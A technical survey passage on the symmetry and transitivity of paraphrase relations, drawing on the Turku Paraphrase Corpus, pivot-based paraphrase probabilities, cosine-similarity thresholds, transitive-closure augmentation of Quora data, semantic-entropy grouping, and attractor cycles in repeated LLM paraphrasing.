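Annotators at the University of Turku recorded direction on a much larger scale in the Turku Paraphrase Corpus, a collection of Finnish sentence pairs. Most pairs come from two independently written sets of Finnish subtitles for the same film or television episode. *Annotation guidelines for the Turku Paraphrase Corpus* (Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues, 2021) reserves label 4 for pairs in which either statement can replace the other in every reasonably imaginable context. If only the more detailed statement can be replaced this way, the annotator adds an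 arrow, > or <, pointing to the more general one.

The pair "President Niinistö traveled" and "Niinistö traveled" receives an arrow because the office is temporary, so the title adds information. "Football player Diego Maradona" and "Diego Maradona" receive a plain 4 because his profession counts as general knowledge. Such knowledge plays the role of B in the logical definition, and the guidelines cover many of these cases individually. They also treat "always" as more precise than "usually", just as "all patients" is more precise than "most patients".

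Sometimes each statement contains a detail that the other lacks. "How was last night?" mentions the night, while "How did it go for you yesterday?" mentions the person. Such pairs receive label 3, which is for statements that mean the same in their present context but not in every context. The relation is again symmetric, but only because neither statement can always replace the other.

Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues (2021), in *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus*, give label counts for the 5,375 test pairs in the first release. Annotators had created 786 of these by editing a pair until it deserved a plain 4. Without the edited pairs, the counts are as follows:

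| Relation between the two statements | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other, apart from style or minor grammatical differences | 1,363 | 29.7% |
| Only the more detailed one can be replaced | 2,143 | 46.7% |
| Same meaning in the present context only | 990 | 21.6% |
| Related, but not paraphrases | 93 | 2.0% |

One-way pairs are the largest group, although the project told its annotators not to let one statement say more than the other. Their share is much higher than the 28% that Gold and colleagues found, probably because the Turku test is harder to pass. It requires a replacement to work in every context, whereas Gold and colleagues only needed six of ten workers to agree that one sentence made the other true. The Turku annotators also looked for pairs with very different wording and skipped trivial changes, which may have raised the share of one-way pairs.

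The labels are not fully reliable. In *Towards diverse and contextually anchored paraphrase modeling*, Kanerva, Ginter and colleagues (2023) had at least two annotators independently label 2,025 of the 104,645 pairs in the final corpus. The whole team then settled the disagreements. Individual annotators chose the team's final label 74% of the time when labels were compared on their numbers and arrows but not on style or minor differences. Even allowing for many labeling errors, one-way paraphrases are a large part of the corpus.

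Both studies compare pairs of sentences that people wrote from a common starting point, such as a line of English dialogue, and neither sentence in a pair is a rewording of the other. A person or program that rewords a given sentence can check each detail against the original, so the proportion of one-way pairs may differ.

Some uses of the corpus discard the arrows. *Quantitative Evaluation of Alternative Translations* (Chang, Pyysalo and colleagues, 2021) counts pairs with an arrow as context-dependent paraphrases in its totals, and the notes to the published data, *Turku paraphrase corpus*, recommend treating them as label 3 under a strict interpretation. This is reasonable for a symmetric threat model, since the pairs fail in one direction, but a threat model that lets a paraphrase remove details and not add them needs the arrows.

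### Exchanging the sentences in a classifier

Some programs that compare two sentences must give the same answer in either order. For the search experiments in their 2023 article, Kanerva and colleagues trained a network that turns each sentence into a vector separately, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. That angle is the same in either order, so the score is symmetric and cannot show which sentence is more general.

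The classifier in *Finnish Paraphrase Corpus* takes both sentences as a single input, one after the other, and combines what it computes about them in a fixed order. This design does not guarantee consistent answers when the sentences are swapped. A plain 4 should stay the same after a swap, but > should become <, so a test that counts every changed answer as an error would penalise a classifier for getting the direction right.

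Kanerva and colleagues evaluated this classifier with the F-score, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. It scored 71.7 out of 100 on label 4 without an arrow, but only 53.2 on < and 54.3 on >. When it predicted an arrow, it was right only about 53% of the time, which is too inaccurate to enforce a rule against adding details. Each test pair appeared in only one order, so these scores do not measure how often swapping the two texts would produce inconsistent answers.

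Averaging a yes-or-no classifier's scores from both orders guarantees a symmetric result, but not a correct one. The classifier can wrongly accept "Few patients tolerated the drug well" as a paraphrase of "Most patients tolerated the drug well" in both orders.

### The symmetry of a generator

Even if two phrases mean exactly the same thing, a program that produces paraphrases may replace the first with the second far more often than the reverse. An early statistical method, proposed by Bannard and Callison-Burch in 2005, makes it possible to calculate this difference. It finds paraphrases in parallel corpora, which are collections of texts with their translations. Santos and Barreiro note that the method suited the available data, since parallel corpora are far more common than multiple translations of the same text.

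The idea is to translate a phrase into another language and back. Let a and b be two English phrases and f a foreign phrase. The probability of moving from a to b is

p(b|a) = Σ_f p(f|a) p(b|f),

where p(f|a) is the probability that a translates as f, p(b|f) is the probability that f translates as b, and the sum runs over all foreign phrases f.

Suppose that all these probabilities come from a single joint distribution, for example from the counts in one collection of aligned phrases. Then p(a)p(f|a) and p(f)p(a|f) are two ways of writing the probability that a and f occur together, so they are equal. Multiplying the formula by p(a) and making this substitution gives

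p(a)p(b|a) = Σ_f p(f) p(a|f) p(b|f).

Exchanging a and b leaves the right side unchanged. The left side must therefore also equal p(b)p(a|b), and dividing gives

p(b|a) / p(a|b) = p(b) / p(a).

If b is 20 times as common as a, the step from a to b is 20 times as likely as the step back. These invented counts show how this happens:

| English phrase | Aligned with "la plupart des" | Aligned with "la majorité des" | Total |
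|---|---|---|---|
| "the majority of" | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| "most" | 1,960 | 40 | 2,000 |

The probability of reaching "most" from "the majority of" is 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.632. The reverse probability is 0.98 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.0316, exactly one twentieth as large. The difference reflects how common the phrases are, not what they mean.

The ratio also may not follow the direction of entailment. If "Niinistö" is more common than "President Niinistö", the method drops the title more readily than it adds it, which is safe because dropping the title adds no information. But "dog" is also more common than "canid", which covers wolves and foxes too. If the two words share a translation, the method is more likely to replace "canid" with "dog" than the reverse, which adds information.

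A probability cut-off can make this imbalance a one-way perturbation relation. Suppose the threat model allows every rewording with a probability of at least 10%. With the counts above, "Most patients tolerated the drug well" belongs to the perturbation set of "The majority of patients tolerated the drug well", but not the other way round. Allowing every rewording with a probability above zero would restore symmetry, because under a joint distribution either both directions are possible or neither is. A less permissive solution is to apply the cut-off to p(b|a)/p(b), which is the same in both directions because it always equals p(a|b)/p(a).

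The set is symmetric but incomplete, because the method misses any pair without a shared translation in the data. Chang and colleagues looked for Turku subtitle pairs in which both statements matched the same English segment in a large translation dataset. They found 2,136, only 6% of the natural pairs. These texts were short, averaging 3.8 tokens (words or punctuation marks), compared with 8.4 in the full data. The search required whole segments to match, so it is weak evidence of how many shorter phrases the method could find.

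The 20-to-1 ratio also depends on letting the generator return its input unchanged, which happens about 97% of the time for "most" in the example. If the generator must return something different, each phrase can only become the other, and both steps have probability 1. With more than two phrases, the ratio is

[p(b)(1 − p(b|b))] / [p(a)(1 − p(a|a))],

so what matters is how often the original generator would have changed each phrase, as well as how common the phrase is.

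The derivation fails if the translations in the two directions come from separately trained models. The models may give a and f different joint probabilities, in which case p(a)p(f|a) no longer equals p(f)p(a|f). The formula also doesn't apply to a neural network trained to reword sentences directly, because it has no foreign phrase to sum over. Researchers have to measure how likely such a network is to turn a paraphrase back into the original sentence.

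## Why paraphrase is not transitive

Under the strict definition, paraphrase is transitive. Suppose three sentences have the meanings φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, and that, given the background knowledge B, φ₁ and φ₂ entail each other, as do φ₂ and φ₃. In any situation where φ₁ and B are true, φ₂ is true, and because φ₂ and B are true, φ₃ is too. The same argument leads back from φ₃ to φ₁, so the first and third sentences are also paraphrases. The last sentence in a chain of any length therefore means the same as the source.

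This argument assumes that every entailment is exact and that every sentence has only one meaning. If a chain of paraphrases ends in a different meaning, one of these assumptions must have failed. Either can fail, because people accept slightly inexact rewordings and many sentences are ambiguous.

### Small differences that add up

Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis define entailment by what a reader would conclude is most likely true, but a chain of likely conclusions can end in a false one. Suppose someone reads that between 61 and 70 of the 100 patients in a trial had no side effects. If every number in that range is equally likely, there is a 90% chance that between 62 and 71 patients had none. The reverse inference is just as likely to be correct. But ten such steps lead to the statement that between 71 and 80 patients had no side effects, which contradicts the first statement.

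Ordinary rewordings change the meaning less evenly. This invented chain starts from "Most patients tolerated the drug well":

| Next sentence | What the step loses |
|---|---|
| "Most patients had few problems with the drug" | How severe the effects were. A patient with one severe reaction had few problems but did not tolerate the drug well. |
| "Few patients had problems with the drug" | The minor problems of the majority. If 90 of 100 patients had one headache each, most had few problems, but it is false that few had problems. |
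| "The drug caused almost no problems" | The difference between counting patients and counting problems. If three patients had 20 problems each, few patients had problems, but there were 60 problems. |
| "The drug is safe" | The limits of the trial. One death among 1,000 patients may count as almost no problems, and other patients may react differently. |

Each step could pass as a paraphrase on a quick reading. But if 70 of 100 patients in a trial each had one mild headache and the other 30 had severe reactions, "Most patients tolerated the drug well" is true and "The drug is safe" is false.

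All five sentences are favourable, so the chain is harmless for a classifier that only separates favourable from unfavourable statements. It matters to someone collecting safety claims, because the last sentence makes one and the first does not. The differences in meaning add up quickly because the last three steps all make the drug sound better, whereas differences in opposite directions could partly cancel.

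Steps in opposite directions can cause a different problem. *Reluctant Paraphrase*, a study of restructuring text, counts two sentences as paraphrases if one is true in every situation where the other is true. Either sentence may be the more specific one, so the relation is symmetric. Under this definition, "A nurse gave the drug" is a paraphrase of both "A nurse gave the drug in the morning" and "A nurse gave the drug in the evening", but those two are not paraphrases of each other. Going from the morning sentence to the evening one takes two steps, the first dropping the time and the second adding a different time.

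Dropping details doesn't break transitivity if no step may add any, because one-way entailment is transitive. A threat model that allows only such steps is a preorder, like blur without a cap. Entailment can be made symmetric by requiring it in both directions, which gives an equivalence relation, or by accepting it in either direction, which gives a tolerance relation that need not be transitive. Gold and colleagues found that people's judgements fall somewhere in between.

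If a step may drop any amount of detail, two steps can connect any two statements about events. The first step leads to "Something happened", which every such statement entails, and the second leads from there to the other statement.

### The arithmetic of a similarity threshold

Many programs accept two sentences as paraphrases if the cosine of the angle between their vectors reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of 25.8°. The test is reflexive and symmetric, but angles can add up:

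θ(a, c) ≤ θ(a, b) + θ(b, c),

where θ(a, b) is the angle between the vectors of sentences a and b. The two sides are equal if both steps turn the vector in the same direction within one plane. After n such steps the cosine is cos(n × 25.8°), which is the worst case until the angle reaches 180°. If each step instead turns at right angles to all the earlier ones, the cosines multiply, giving 0.9ⁿ.

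| Steps | Largest possible angle | Cosine in the worst case | Cosine with turns at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8° | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 51.7° | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 77.5° | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 103.4° | −0.23 | 0.66 |

In both cases the second step falls below the threshold. To guarantee that five steps keep a cosine of at least 0.9 with the source, each step may turn the vector by at most 5.2°, which requires a cosine of about 0.996 per step. If the turns are at right angles to each other, each step still needs a cosine of about 0.979. Thresholds this strict would probably reject many good paraphrases.

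Sentence vectors usually have hundreds of dimensions, so random turns are nearly at right angles to each other and the worst case is unlikely to arise by chance. But an attacker can choose steps that turn in the same direction. Seven such steps would connect any two vectors, just as 32 steps connected any two photographs under the pixel threat model. Real chains may not get that far, because each step needs an actual sentence with a suitable vector.

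This arithmetic limits how much the vector changes, which can be a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, altered only the key fact in correct answers, for example replacing Paris with Madrid as the capital of France. Over 1,000 such pairs, a general-purpose sentence encoder gave an average cosine similarity of 0.91. A contradiction with that average score would pass a threshold of 0.9 in a single step.

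### Sentences with two meanings

Two paraphrase steps can change a sentence's meaning even if neither step is inexact, because the middle sentence can be ambiguous. "I cannot recommend this drug too highly" can mean that no praise would be excessive, or that the drug deserves only moderate praise. It is a paraphrase of "I recommend this drug very strongly" in the first reading, and of "I can give this drug only a lukewarm recommendation" in the second. These two sentences are not paraphrases of each other, and a classifier should probably give them different labels. A chain preserves the label if every step preserves it, but this rule does not help here because the middle sentence has no single correct label.

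Single words are often ambiguous in this way. In *Semantic Clustering of Pivot Paraphrases*, Apidianaki, Verzeni and McCarthy examined English words that Bannard and Callison-Burch's method had linked through French translations. The paraphrases of the noun "figure" included "number", "amount" and "statistic", but also "person" and "personality". "Personality" could not replace "figure" in a sentence about a budget of 5.5 billion euros.

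To separate the senses, Apidianaki and colleagues built a graph of each word's paraphrases. They linked two paraphrases if they shared a French translation and appeared in similar enough contexts. They treated unconnected parts of the graph as different senses, and the paraphrases of "figure" fell into separate parts for quantities and people. The graph did not include "figure" itself, which would have connected the two parts.

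The automatic grouping was compared with substitutes that people had suggested for the same words in particular sentences. In this reference data, 63 of 133 words had more than one group of paraphrases. The words came from a test of word substitution, so the proportion may differ for English words in general. On one measure of agreement with the reference data, the automatic grouping scored higher than putting all of a word's paraphrases into a single group (0.601 against 0.526), but it scored lower on another (0.629 against 0.681).

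Context removes much of this ambiguity. Apidianaki and colleagues note that the paraphrases of "final figure" include "total amount" and "end result" but no words for people. But whole sentences can still be ambiguous. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) gives two sentences that are paraphrases only if "club" means a nightclub and not, for instance, a sports club. Similarly, some idioms paraphrase a literal expression only in their idiomatic sense.

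Exact paraphrase becomes transitive again if it holds between particular readings of sentences rather than between the sentences themselves. A fixed context can determine the reading, but it has to stay the same along the whole chain. This restriction matters because many of the Turku pairs had the same meaning only in the context they were given in.

### Assuming transitivity in a dataset

To get more training data, some researchers assume that paraphrase is transitive. Chen, Ji and Evans (2020), in *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, did this with Quora Question Pairs, a collection of questions from the website Quora. The collection labels two questions as duplicates if the same answer would serve for both, and Chen, Ji and Evans treat duplicates as paraphrases.

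If this definition of duplicates means that at least one answer suits both questions, then duplication is a tolerance relation, which need not be transitive. One question can share an answer with a second question and a different answer with a third, while the second and third share none. If duplicates had to have exactly the same suitable answers, duplication would be an equivalence relation and therefore transitive.

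Chen, Ji and Evans built a graph of questions with a positive link for each pair labelled as paraphrases and a negative link for each pair labelled as different. They grouped questions connected by positive links into clusters and labelled every pair within a cluster as paraphrases. If a negative link joined two clusters, they labelled every pair across them as different. This increased the training set by 60.7%, from 363,846 pairs to 584,876.

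The method also exposed conflicts, in which a pair within a cluster already had the label "different". There were 88 in the training set and two in the test set. Chen, Ji and Evans judged all 90 to be labelling errors and changed them to paraphrases, although they mention removing or inspecting such pairs as alternatives. They list every pair, and the list is a mixture:

| First question | Second question | Relation |
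|---|---|---|
| "What is the color of the sun?" | "What is the colour of the Sun?" | Same question |
| "How can you be more attractive?" | "What can I do to make myself more attractive?" | Same question in practice |
| "Could the U.S. take over the world?" | "How could the U.S. take over the world?" | The second assumes that the answer to the first is yes |
| "When do people usually get married?" | "Why do people get married?" | Different questions |
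| "Can hamsters eat carrot?" | "Can hamsters eat honey?" | Different questions |
| "What superpower would you like to have?" | "What superpower would you not want, and why?" | Opposite questions |

The original label was plainly wrong for the first pair, and changing it improved the data, but the original label for the marriage questions was right. Either someone had wrongly labelled two questions along the path as paraphrases, or several acceptable steps had added up to a different question. We cannot tell which happened, because the list gives only the two ends of each path.

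The method could find a conflict only where someone had already labelled the two ends of a path as different, so the 90 conflicts do not give a failure rate for transitivity. The method also added more than 114,000 new paraphrase pairs across the training and test sets, and nobody checked these for changes in meaning. The true number of failures could be much higher than 90. Some of the 90, such as the questions about the sun, are not failures. To estimate a rate, people would have to judge a random sample of the inferred pairs.

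The classifier's results do not settle the question either. Training on the enlarged and relabelled data raised accuracy on the original test set from 90.35% to 90.96%. Accuracy rose much more, from 89.72% to 94.19%, on a test set enlarged and relabelled in the same way, but about two thirds of the paraphrase pairs in that set came from the transitivity rule. A classifier trained on data generated by a rule will score higher on a test built with the same rule.

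### Limiting the length of the chain

Shakeel, Karim and Khan (2019) are more cautious in *A Multi-cascaded Model with Data Augmentation for Enhanced Paraphrase Detection*. They call transitivity a strong property for paraphrases, especially in noisy text, and limit the number of intermediate texts in a chain to K. A chain has at most two steps when K = 1, and removing the limit gives the transitive closure.

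For the Quora questions, which they regard as clean text, they used the full closure and found 214 conflicts in their version of the training set. Like Chen, Ji and Evans, they kept the inferred label and discarded the original. They found no conflicts in the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, but this is weak evidence for transitivity because few of the corpus's sentences appear in more than one pair. The closure therefore added only 368 labels to the existing 5,506, counting each pair in both orders.

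They tested the limit on a collection of tweets, again counting each pair in both orders:

| Intermediate tweets allowed | Paraphrase labels | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,992 | – |
| 1 | 30,738 | 4 |
| 2 | 59,538 | 14 |
| 3 | 90,042 | 22 |
| No limit | 94,722 | 23 |

Shakeel and colleagues saw that meaning tended to change along the path in the inferred pairs, and they advise against using the full closure for text of this kind. The classifier's scores only slightly support limiting the chaining. With additional linguistic features, the best F-score with chained pairs was 67.7 for K = 1 and 67.0 for the full closure. The score was 75.4 without any added pairs and 69.1 with only the reversed pairs added, so chaining cannot explain the whole drop.

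Inferring that two texts are different is also risky. If paraphrase were an exact equivalence, then whenever a is a paraphrase of b and b is not a paraphrase of c, a would not be a paraphrase of c. This does not follow for a tolerance relation, such as living within a mile of someone. On the Quora data, adding negative labels between whole clusters lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 89.9%. Shakeel and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that the method multiplied. For example, an annotator had labelled "How can I hack Facebook?" as different from a question asking whether there was a way to do it, and the method spread this label to every rewording of either question.

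Limiting the length of a paraphrase chain does not make the relation transitive because, as with capped blur, two permitted chains can combine into one that exceeds the limit. If the cosine similarity between consecutive sentences can be as low as 0.9, the similarity between the first and last sentences can fall to 0.62 even with only one sentence between them.

### Grouping answers by meaning

Transitivity also matters for semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about an answer. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers to the same question and group those with the same meaning. They then calculate

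SE(x) = −Σ_c p(c|x) log p(c|x),

where x is the question, c is a group of answers, and p(c|x) is the total probability of the answers in that group. In their example, a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of 0.94, but grouping the first two lowers it to 0.33.

Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other in the context of the question. Kuhn and colleagues use a classifier to judge this, and compare each new answer only with the first member of each group. This saves time and would be correct if the classifier's judgements were transitive. If they are not, the order of the answers can affect the result. Suppose the classifier accepts a and b as equivalent, and also b and c, but not a and c. If a comes first, b joins its group and c starts a new one. If b comes first,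 a and c both join its group. With equally likely answers, the entropy is 0.64 in the first case and 0 in the second.

Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that their equivalence is slightly "soft" and not strictly transitive, but found that this caused no noticeable difficulty in practice. The classifier agreed with their manual labels 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. Most answers were short and concerned a single fact, which leaves little room for gradual change in meaning. When they sampled answers with much more randomness, many were nonsense and the classifier's accuracy fell to 61%.

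*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same shortcut. In one of its examples, a model was asked when a television service began, and answered "1998" once and 1 October 1998 twice. The date entails the year, but the year does not entail the date, so the method's strict test put them in separate groups and wrongly treated the model as uncertain. A more lenient test would group them together, but it could also accept "1998" and "5 March 1998" as equivalent, and the year would then connect two incompatible dates.

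How far such an error spreads depends on the grouping method. If every member must match the first, any two members are at most two steps apart. *HEDGE* (2025), a method for detecting false answers about images, merges all answers connected by a chain of links, which can be based on either mutual entailment or cosine similarity. *VISTA* (2026) also merges chains of mutual entailments, and tells its entailment judge to ignore differences in level of detail. Once the links are fixed, the order of the answers doesn't affect the groups. But the groups are transitive closures, so if a judge accepted every step in the drug chain, "Most patients tolerated the drug well" and "The drug is safe" would end up in the same group.

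Entailment and vector similarity seem to group short answers about equally well. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares both kinds of grouping with a human rater's and reports pairwise agreement between 0.79 and 0.89. These figures do not isolate errors caused by chaining.

### Degrees of similarity instead of groups

Some methods are designed to keep a few wrong links from merging two groups. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) defines equivalence as transitive but allows for a language model sometimes misjudging it. It uses spectral clustering to handle these errors. Spectral clustering looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them, so a single mistaken link need not join two large groups. But a long chain with evenly spaced links has no natural place to divide it.

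Other methods avoid fixed groups altogether. Kernel Language Entropy, which Alexander Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates uncertainty directly from a network of similarities between answers. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, allow an answer to belong partly to several groups. They argue that ambiguity and variation in wording often violate strict equivalence. For each pair of answers i and j they calculate

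W = S_emb^η · S_nli^(1−η),

where S_emb is the cosine similarity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, S_nli is the product of the entailment scores in the two directions, and η is 0.5 in their experiments. A contradictory pair with a cosine of 0.91 has a rescaled similarity of 0.955. If its entailment product is 0.01, W is only about 0.1. The entailment scores thus correct the main weakness of the cosine.

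Hoche and colleagues argue that how two answers are compared matters more than how they are grouped. Entailment models gave an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a much longer sentence. They therefore trained an encoder to detect whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Using it in existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 test settings.

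"Gives the same answer to this question" is an equivalence relation if every response gives exactly one answer, so the encoder has a transitive relation to learn. But the encoder's scores are still cosines, and with any cut-off below 1, small differences can again add up over a chain of paraphrases. A threat model needs a cut-off because a sentence either belongs to S(x) or does not. Graded scores help most when a program compares each new sentence with the source instead of the previous sentence.

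### Paraphrase beside the image relations

In the following table, relighting means any change in the lighting of the same scene, with no limit and no clipping. Strict equivalence means that each sentence exactly entails the other, with one reading per sentence and fixed background knowledge.

| Relation | Symmetric | Transitive | What a chain can reach beyond a single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel ball | Yes | No | Any photograph of the same size |
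| Capped blur | No | No | Stronger blurs of the source |
| Uncapped blur | No | Yes | Nothing new |
| Relighting | Yes | Yes | Nothing new |
| Strict equivalence | Yes | Yes | Nothing new |
| Paraphrase as people judge it | Roughly | No | Sentences with a different meaning |

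## What happens when a generator is applied to its own output

Even where a chain of allowed steps can end in a different meaning, a particular generator may never produce such a chain. How far the meaning drifts depends on what the generator does when each output is fed back as the next input. This repeated application can happen without anyone planning it, for example when one person has a language model polish a message and the recipient has another model reword it.

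### The two-step set

The two-step set of x contains everything that two allowed steps can reach:

S²(x) = ⋃ S(x′), with x′ running over all members of S(x).

For a learned perturbation set this becomes

S²(x) = {g(z₂, g(z₁, x)) : ‖z₁‖ ≤ ε and ‖z₂‖ ≤ ε}.

A relation is transitive exactly when S²(x), the set reachable from x in two steps, lies inside S(x) for every x. For blur and noise, variances add, so a formula gives S²(x). A trained network has no such formula, so the only way to check whether its relation is transitive is to run it on its own output.

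Training a generator on single steps does not determine what it does to its own output. In Wong and Kolter's pairs of corrupted pictures, the source x is always clean. Suppose two generators agree on every clean picture but differ on degraded ones. Given a picture of a dog in fog, the first thickens the fog slightly and the second draws a truck. Because no degraded picture is ever the source, both generators have the same training loss and the same approximation error, and the theorem about that error applies equally to both. Their one-step sets are identical for every clean picture, but only the second generator's two-step set for the clean dog picture contains a truck.

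The truck is an extreme case, since neural networks often produce similar outputs for similar inputs. But a picture at the highest corruption level is not very similar to a clean one. The prior network also receives the degraded picture as input at the second step, so training does not constrain even the position and size of the second set.

We found no test of a learned corruption generator on its own output, though one may exist. Such a test would be easy to run on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The program that added fog to the training images could add it a second time, and one could then measure how close two steps of the generator come to the result. This would check whether the set of images the generator can reach in two steps includes real double corruptions, but not whether it excludes images of other classes, such as trucks.

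Programs that edit pictures on request give some idea of what can go wrong. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave nine of them pairs of instructions in which the second undoes the first, so a perfect editor would return the original. They scored similarity to the original from 0 to 100. After one pair of instructions the best editor scored 63.2, and after ten pairs none scored above 30.4. Most scores changed little over the last five pairs, perhaps because little of the original was left. The experiment was small, with six sets of tasks, and it tested editors that follow instructions rather than corruption generators.

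*Déjà-VAE* (2026), a paper on consistent image editing, isolates the effect of repetition in one test by requesting no change for fifty turns. In another test, an editor pastes ten objects into a scene and then removes them in reverse order. In the example shown, the paper's own method kept the scene intact, one rival method also erased a parked car, and others shifted the colours. This single example, chosen to illustrate a new method, is weak evidence of how often such damage occurs.

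### A chain of three wordings

For text, a small invented example shows how a source can get lost. Suppose a language model rewords a doctor's opinion of a drug and has only three wordings to choose from:

- A: "I recommend this drug very strongly"
- B: "I cannot recommend this drug too highly"
- C: "I can give this drug only a lukewarm recommendation"

Wording B is ambiguous, so it can pass as a paraphrase of both wording A and wording C, even though A and C disagree. The table gives the probability that the generator produces each wording next.

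| Current wording | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

This is a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. Starting from A, the probabilities develop as follows:

| Steps | At A | At B | At C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 66% | 32% | 2% |
| 5 | 43.3% | 46.1% | 10.6% |
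| 10 | 30.5% | 49.7% | 19.8% |
| Limit | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The 2% is the probability of moving from A to B and then from B to C, 0.2 × 0.1. Even an exhaustive test of single steps from A would never find C. After n steps, the chance of being at C is

1/4 − (1/2)·0.8ⁿ + (1/4)·0.6ⁿ.

Starting from C gives the same probabilities with A and C exchanged. After n steps, the chance of ending at A is 0.8ⁿ higher if the doctor wrote A than if the doctor wrote C. That difference is 64 percentage points after two steps, 11 after ten and 1 after twenty. Because the sampling is random, someone who sees only the twentieth wording can hardly tell which opinion the doctor expressed.

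Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, state the general rule. Let X and Y be the probability distributions over sentences that result from two different sources, and let P be the table of transition probabilities. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how easily one can tell the two distributions apart. Between the chains that start at A and at C, it falls from 2.24 after two steps to 0.46 after five and 0.05 after ten. Another rewording can never make the two sources easier to distinguish, just as restoring a photograph cannot add information about the dog.

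The inequality allows the divergence to stay the same. If the model never moved between strong and lukewarm recommendations, even through an ambiguous sentence, the two meanings would remain distinct forever. The chain could still lose information about which strongly worded sentence it started from, but that loss would be harmless.

If the model must change the wording at every step, A and C both become B, and B becomes A or C with equal probability. After one step, it is impossible to tell whether the chain started at A or C, yet the chain alternates forever between B and one of the other two.

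The result is different again if the model always chooses the most likely output (greedy decoding). With the original probabilities, it never leaves A. If it must change the wording, and A is slightly more likely than C as a paraphrase of B, a chain that starts at A alternates between A and B. A chain that starts at C runs C, B, A, B, A and never returns to C. Any generator whose output depends only on its input, and which can produce only finitely many sentences, must eventually repeat a sentence and then follow the same loop, which need not include the source.

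### Cycles in repeated paraphrase

Real language models fall into similar loops. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences over 15 rounds. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the most probable one became the next input. If T₀ is the source and Tᵢ is the text after round i, their two-step periodicity score is

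τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) · Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂), with i running from 3 to M.

M is the number of rounds, and d is the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A model that alternates exactly between two texts scores 1. Six of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Periodicity score τ |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.83 |
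| GPT-4o | 0.81 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.60 |

Qwen2.5-72B also had a particularly strong cycle, in both Chinese and English. Even Llama3-70B's score means that texts two rounds apart differed by only 0.40 on average, whereas Wang and colleagues give a distance of 0.68 for a direct paraphrase. A model that settled on one text would also score 1, so τ alone does not prove alternation. The paper's grids of distances between all the rounds do show alternation, with even-numbered rounds resembling one another and odd-numbered rounds doing the same.

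Perplexity measures how predictable each step is. It equals 1 if the model is certain of every word and rises with its uncertainty. The perplexity of each text given the previous one quickly fell to a low level. Reverse perplexity, which measures how hard it is to reconstruct a text from the next one, started high and then fell to about the same level. So the model has difficulty reconstructing a text that a person wrote from its paraphrase, but once inside the cycle, it can go back about as easily as forward.

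The cycles were hard to break. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4o-mini's temperature, the setting that controls randomness, from 0.6 to 1.5. The texts varied more, but the model still alternated, and above 1.5 it wrote nonsense. Neither choosing a paraphrasing instruction at random for each round nor switching between four models stopped the cycle. A detailed instruction to vary vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score on paragraphs from 0.80 to 0.67.

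They also tried altering 5% of the text after every round:

| Alteration | Periodicity score τ |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 0.73 |
| Inserting or deleting at random | 0.66 |
| Swapping words | 0.62 |

Replacing synonyms had little effect, probably because the models were mostly swapping synonyms after the first round anyway. The alterations may have directly caused part of the larger drops, since two texts with separate random changes differ even if the model has cycled perfectly.

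Wang and colleagues link the cycles to a task's invertibility, meaning the model can reconstruct its previous input. A text is a paraphrase of its own paraphrase, so returning to the original text is always a correct answer. They tested four other tasks they consider invertible. Translating between English and Chinese scored 0.87, polishing 0.86, clarifying 0.83, and switching between informal and formal style 0.65.

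Invertibility explains why a model can return to an earlier wording, but a sentence usually has many other paraphrases, so something must make the model more likely to produce the earlier one. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model its previous text and required the new text to differ from both the current and previous ones, its outputs began to repeat every three steps. This suggests that a model returns to a wording it tends to produce as soon as its instructions allow.

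A high score doesn't require invertibility either. Converting a photograph to greyscale is irreversible, but further conversions change nothing, so τ equals 1. Clarifying may partly work this way, since a model can run out of sentences to simplify.

### Whether the meaning survives a cycle

A stable cycle does not show that the original meaning survived, because the periodicity score leaves out the source. The sum begins with the distance between T₃ and T₁, so a model could replace the source with an unrelated sentence in the first round, alternate perfectly from then on, and score 1.

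Wang and colleagues separately compared each round with the source, using the cosine similarity of sentence vectors. For most models, similarity dropped in the first round and then stayed fairly steady. Models with higher periodicity scores also tended to produce text closer to the source, and Wang and colleagues infer that the cycles preserve the core meaning. This evidence is limited, because contradictory answers can also have similar vectors, as Hoche and colleagues found.

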